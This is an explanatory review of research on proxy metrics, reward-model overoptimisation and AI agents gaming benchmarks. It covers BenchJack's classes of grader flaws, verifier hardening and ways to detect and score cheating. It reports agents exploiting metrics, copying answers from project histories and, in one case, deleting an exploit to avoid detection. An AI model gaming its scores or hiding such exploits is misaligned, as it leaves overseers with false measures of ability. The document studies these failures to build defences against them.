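Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to keep every omitted feature at its starting value, so that a gain on the proxy is a real gain. This can be very restrictive. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units, so the system can't improve on its starting total of 16.

A guardrail applies this remedy to one measured feature. Features that nobody has identified are much harder to protect. A rough substitute is to limit how far a system may move from its earlier behaviour in any direction.

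The other remedy is for the human to update the goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the features where a small gain is worth the most relative to the resources it uses. In the example, the human first chooses revenue and engagement. Once all four features reach 5, trading one for another no longer helps, and the human should stop the system.

This works only if the human knows which features matter most, the robot doesn't obstruct updates, and the world changes little between them. The robot must also be efficient, meaning it doesn't destroy a feature for no benefit. Otherwise, it could ruin an omitted feature before the human reacts, and in the worst case the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately.

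The second remedy amounts to repeated revalidation, which suggests that the timing should depend on how fast a system changes, as it did under Anthropic's original compute trigger. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. To combine them, the human repeatedly lets the robot trade the most valuable feature against the least valuable one, relative to the resources each requires, while everything else stays fixed.

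### A missing measure at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of a missing measure at Amazon. The team used an AI research agent that changes a machine-learning system's set-up, runs an experiment and keeps changes that raise a score. One of the team's systems sorted books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its primary metric, weighted coherence, measured how similar the books in a cluster were.

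The agent found it could raise coherence by making the clusters finer. The deeper levels then broke up into single-book clusters, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. The team added a guardrail on the hierarchy's structure and a measure of how usable the clusters were. The team also showed the agent several metrics, explained why each mattered, and checked the results between runs.

These changes reduced the agent's excessive focus on coherence but did not eliminate it. In 15 runs, with more than 150 experiments, no result met the targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size at the same time. The team concluded that the targets conflicted and moved part of the job to a separate processing step outside the model.

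Coherence rose from 0.348 in the hand-tuned version to 0.692, then fell to 0.633 in the next phase. It fell partly because the genre-purity requirement stopped the agent from recovering coherence by making finer clusters. Someone watching coherence alone would have seen only a setback. The score reached 0.735 after a change of input data.

The study can't show how much the extra metrics helped because the team ran no comparisons without them. The agent also never raised problems with its target, so people had to notice that usability was missing.

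Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, make a stronger case for conflicting metrics, arguing that a model that must do well on several of them has less room for shortcuts that serve only one. Their evidence includes a computer vision experiment in which a method for handling conflicting objectives improved both image labelling and depth estimation. The result supports joint training as a way to learn more general skills, but the experiment doesn't test the metrics against an agent looking for loopholes.

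### True reward that rises and then falls

A measure can also fail because training optimises for it too heavily. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens as a language model optimises this proxy for human preference. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels.

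As they optimised language models against the proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed one of two curves:

- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

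α reflects the early gain and β the damage from optimising too far. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold reward is 1. A d of 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. By d = 4, the gold reward is back to zero. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

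Selection for lucky noise, or regressional Goodhart, can't easily explain the fall in gold reward. If the noise follows a bell curve, this selection makes the gold reward grow more slowly than the proxy but never drop. Unless the noise was unusual, the language models must have produced kinds of answers that the proxy systematically overrated.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which works like the rough limit on changes in behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It could prevent some of the decline, but it didn't improve the gold reward the model reached at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

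*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, adding a length correction to the training objective didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a developer can safely optimise against a proxy trained on a given amount of preference data. It finds that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up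 to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger gold model than Gao's.

The attainable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the gain by only about 25%. A developer who wants to optimise much harder can't rely on collecting more of the same labels.

### Limits in place of weights

If the true reward peaks at a known point, training can aim for that point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures served as the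 true reward.

Raising either component improved the true score up to a point and then reduced it. Because the components were correlated, the best values for the two together differed from the best values found by testing each alone.

The usual method adds the components with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues instead changed the weights during training to bring each component to its target while keeping the model as close as possible to its original behaviour. In the best version, a component below its target got a larger weight, and one above it could get a negative weight, so the model gained nothing from overshooting.

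This method beat a weighted sum given the same number of tuning runs, and it stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. But it did worse when its targets were set 10% too high or too low. Another version, which maximised the components without letting them exceed their limits, also did worse, probably because its training was unstable.

Replacing weights with limits can therefore fix a badly weighted score, but only if someone checks the limits against the true measure. With human users, that would require repeated audits of outcomes. The experiment also used only two components, an old model, and automated measures in place of human judgment.

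### More judges and held-out judges

Another defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that a mistake by one counts for less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in Gao's artificial setting. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

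The experiment pretrained five models separately and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were then used to choose the best of many summaries of Reddit posts. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

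But the ensemble members still made some of the same mistakes, and every one of them rewarded the following changes. During reinforcement learning, the share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which made them safer but less informative.

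Suppose each judge overrates long answers by 3 points and makes random errors of about 4 points. Averaging five independent judges reduces the random error to about 1.8 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.4, but the 3-point bias stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that optimising against an ensemble leads to the behaviour its average member prefers, so any shared bias remains.

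A held-out judge, which plays no part in training, has the same weakness if it learned from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues used two such judges, and the one trained on the same preference data as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than the other, PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested a more complete set of layers at Meta. An AI agent had to create difficult benchmarks for other agents, and its primary metric was how badly two "solver" models did on them. The agent could have gamed this metric by writing impossible tasks, so each benchmark had to include a reference solution that scored at least 0.9 and pass five quality checks, on points such as correctness and feasibility. Other models also attempted the benchmarks, and the agent never saw their results.

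The table gives the scores on the final benchmarks, where lower means harder. In the last two rows, people told the agent to test whether a model can judge researchers' replies to peer reviewers:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron (held out) | Claude Opus 5 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, agent chose the topic | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
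| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

With detailed instructions, Nemotron's score fell about as much as Muse Spark's, so the agent had not simply exploited the weaknesses of its own solvers. The result was easier for Opus 5, perhaps because it is a stronger model.

The quality checks also found problems that the scores couldn't explain. One benchmark's evidence files leaked its answers. Another benchmark cited a book chapter, but the saved file was a copy of a university homepage.

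However, Muse Spark 1.1 created the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and ran all five quality checks. The checks were therefore not independent, and could easily miss errors shared by all the model's roles. Each score also comes from only ten tasks, each attempted once. Detailed human direction affected difficulty most, which suggests that the automated layers were better at rejecting bad benchmarks than at producing good ones.

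### Perfect scores without solving a task

All these defences assume that an agent can't tamper with its score. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with BenchJack, an AI system that looks for ways to cheat on benchmarks. BenchJack maps how a benchmark grades its tasks, scans the code for flaws and builds a working attack. The attack must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

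Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

| Flaw | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Instructions to the judge | An answer can influence a language model that grades it |
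| Weak text matching | An answer can pass by containing the right words |
| Gaps in the grading logic | An easier condition than the real task earns full credit |
| Trust in unsafe output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or an entire benchmark. One flaw that affects an entire benchmark can matter more than dozens of faulty tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

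These results measure vulnerability and don't show that any published score is false. They do show why extra metrics may not help against forgery, since an agent that can alter the harness's output may be able to alter every counter-metric and guardrail the harness calculates. The null model that beat real models on AlpacaEval also exploited the grading process, but by misleading the judge. The best defence is to keep the agent away from the grader, and an outside audit of the work can catch forgeries that get through.

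Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost all the original attacks failed. But when BenchJack searched for new attacks, only four benchmarks had improved by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. A retest that repeated only the original attacks would have wrongly passed them.

Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks on the four better-designed benchmarks from near 100% to under 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack found no remaining attacks. The other six benchmarks had riskier designs, so Wang and colleagues left them out of these repeated repairs. Small patches can't fix a design that, for example, runs the agent and the grader in the same process.

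### Hardening a test without breaking it

A repair can also make a test reject honest solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the grading code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

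Zeng and colleagues then used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to make the tests more secure against stronger models. They moved grading into a separate environment that receives only the files it needs. Luna then repeatedly attacked the grader and repaired the weaknesses it found. They accepted a repair only if a reviewer model found that it hadn't changed the task, known honest solutions still passed, and a model starting from scratch could still solve the task.

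The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as percentages of attempts. The first column of results is from ordinary runs, and the other two are from runs where the researchers told the model to cheat:

| Version of the tests | Tasks solved | Successful cheating | Successful cheating with grading code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate grading | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
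| One repair, with acceptance checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, without those checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Repeated repairs, with the checks | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Of the two single-repair versions, the one without acceptance checks allowed less cheating, but it also cut the share of tasks solved by almost 11 points because some repairs blocked honest solutions. The solve rate was therefore a useful counter-metric. Repeated repairs with the checks blocked more attacks than either single repair and lowered honest performance by only about two points compared with the original tests.

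Hardening was much less effective against an attacker who could read the grading code, and Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of those attempts. The last column may be more relevant for public benchmarks, since models can see the benchmarks' code in training.

Of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit across three benchmarks, 201 had no successful attacks in three attempts after hardening. Some of those 201 may still be exploitable, because three attempts will miss an attack that works one time in five about half the time.

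### Detecting cheating and scoring the runs

Some developers look for cheating after a run. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, states that all four of the agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, because models could find solutions in a project's history or on the web. Poolside removed the leaked history, sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and checked its own runs with an automated judge and manual review, finding no significant cheating. This is better than publishing an unchecked score, but Poolside was checking its own results, with a judge it had designed to look for those particular tricks.

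Ordinary logs often don't contain enough evidence to show whether cheating affected a score. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of them, though this isn't an estimate of how often models cheat in general. The benchmarks' own records almost never showed whether an attempt had changed the result, so *BenchShield* recommends checking a benchmark for weaknesses before a run and recording extra evidence during it.

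A more reliable way to catch some cheating is to plant a loophole and watch whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) built such loopholes into text-based games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applied the idea to command-line tasks. An alert in the second test always means the agent opened the forbidden files. But the test misses every other form of cheating, so the cheating rates it reports are lower bounds.

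Lower bounds can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose model A uses the planted loophole in 3% of runs and cheats in other ways in 2%, while model B's rates are 2% and 6%. B looks more honest on a test that counts only the planted loophole, although it cheats in at least 6% of runs and A in at most 5%.

Finding where in a long run the cheating happened is harder still. Li and colleagues at Meta developed HackBench to test whether AI research agents can do this, and concluded that current agents are not good enough at it.

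Once testers have found cheating, they have to decide how to score the run. Suppose 100 runs include 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 successes obtained by cheating. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives a score of 70%. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, but assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That score may be too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 50%, the safest default when the score is supposed to show honest ability. This score may understate what the model could do if the loophole were closed, so testers should also publish the cheating rate and, where possible, rerun those tasks on a repaired test.

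Wang and colleagues describe a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Counting those answers as failures would reduce the score to about 61%.

Detection errors also affect the score. If a judge catches 70% of the cheating in the 100 runs and wrongly flags 2% of the honest successes, it removes 14 of the 20 cheated successes and one honest success. The reported score is then 55% instead of the correct 50%. Planting a loophole can help testers estimate the judge's miss rate, because they know which runs used it, though the judge may do worse on loopholes nobody planted.

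A falling rate of detected cheating may also mean either that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better. Wang and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview ran an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. Testers should therefore keep run records where the agent can't change them.
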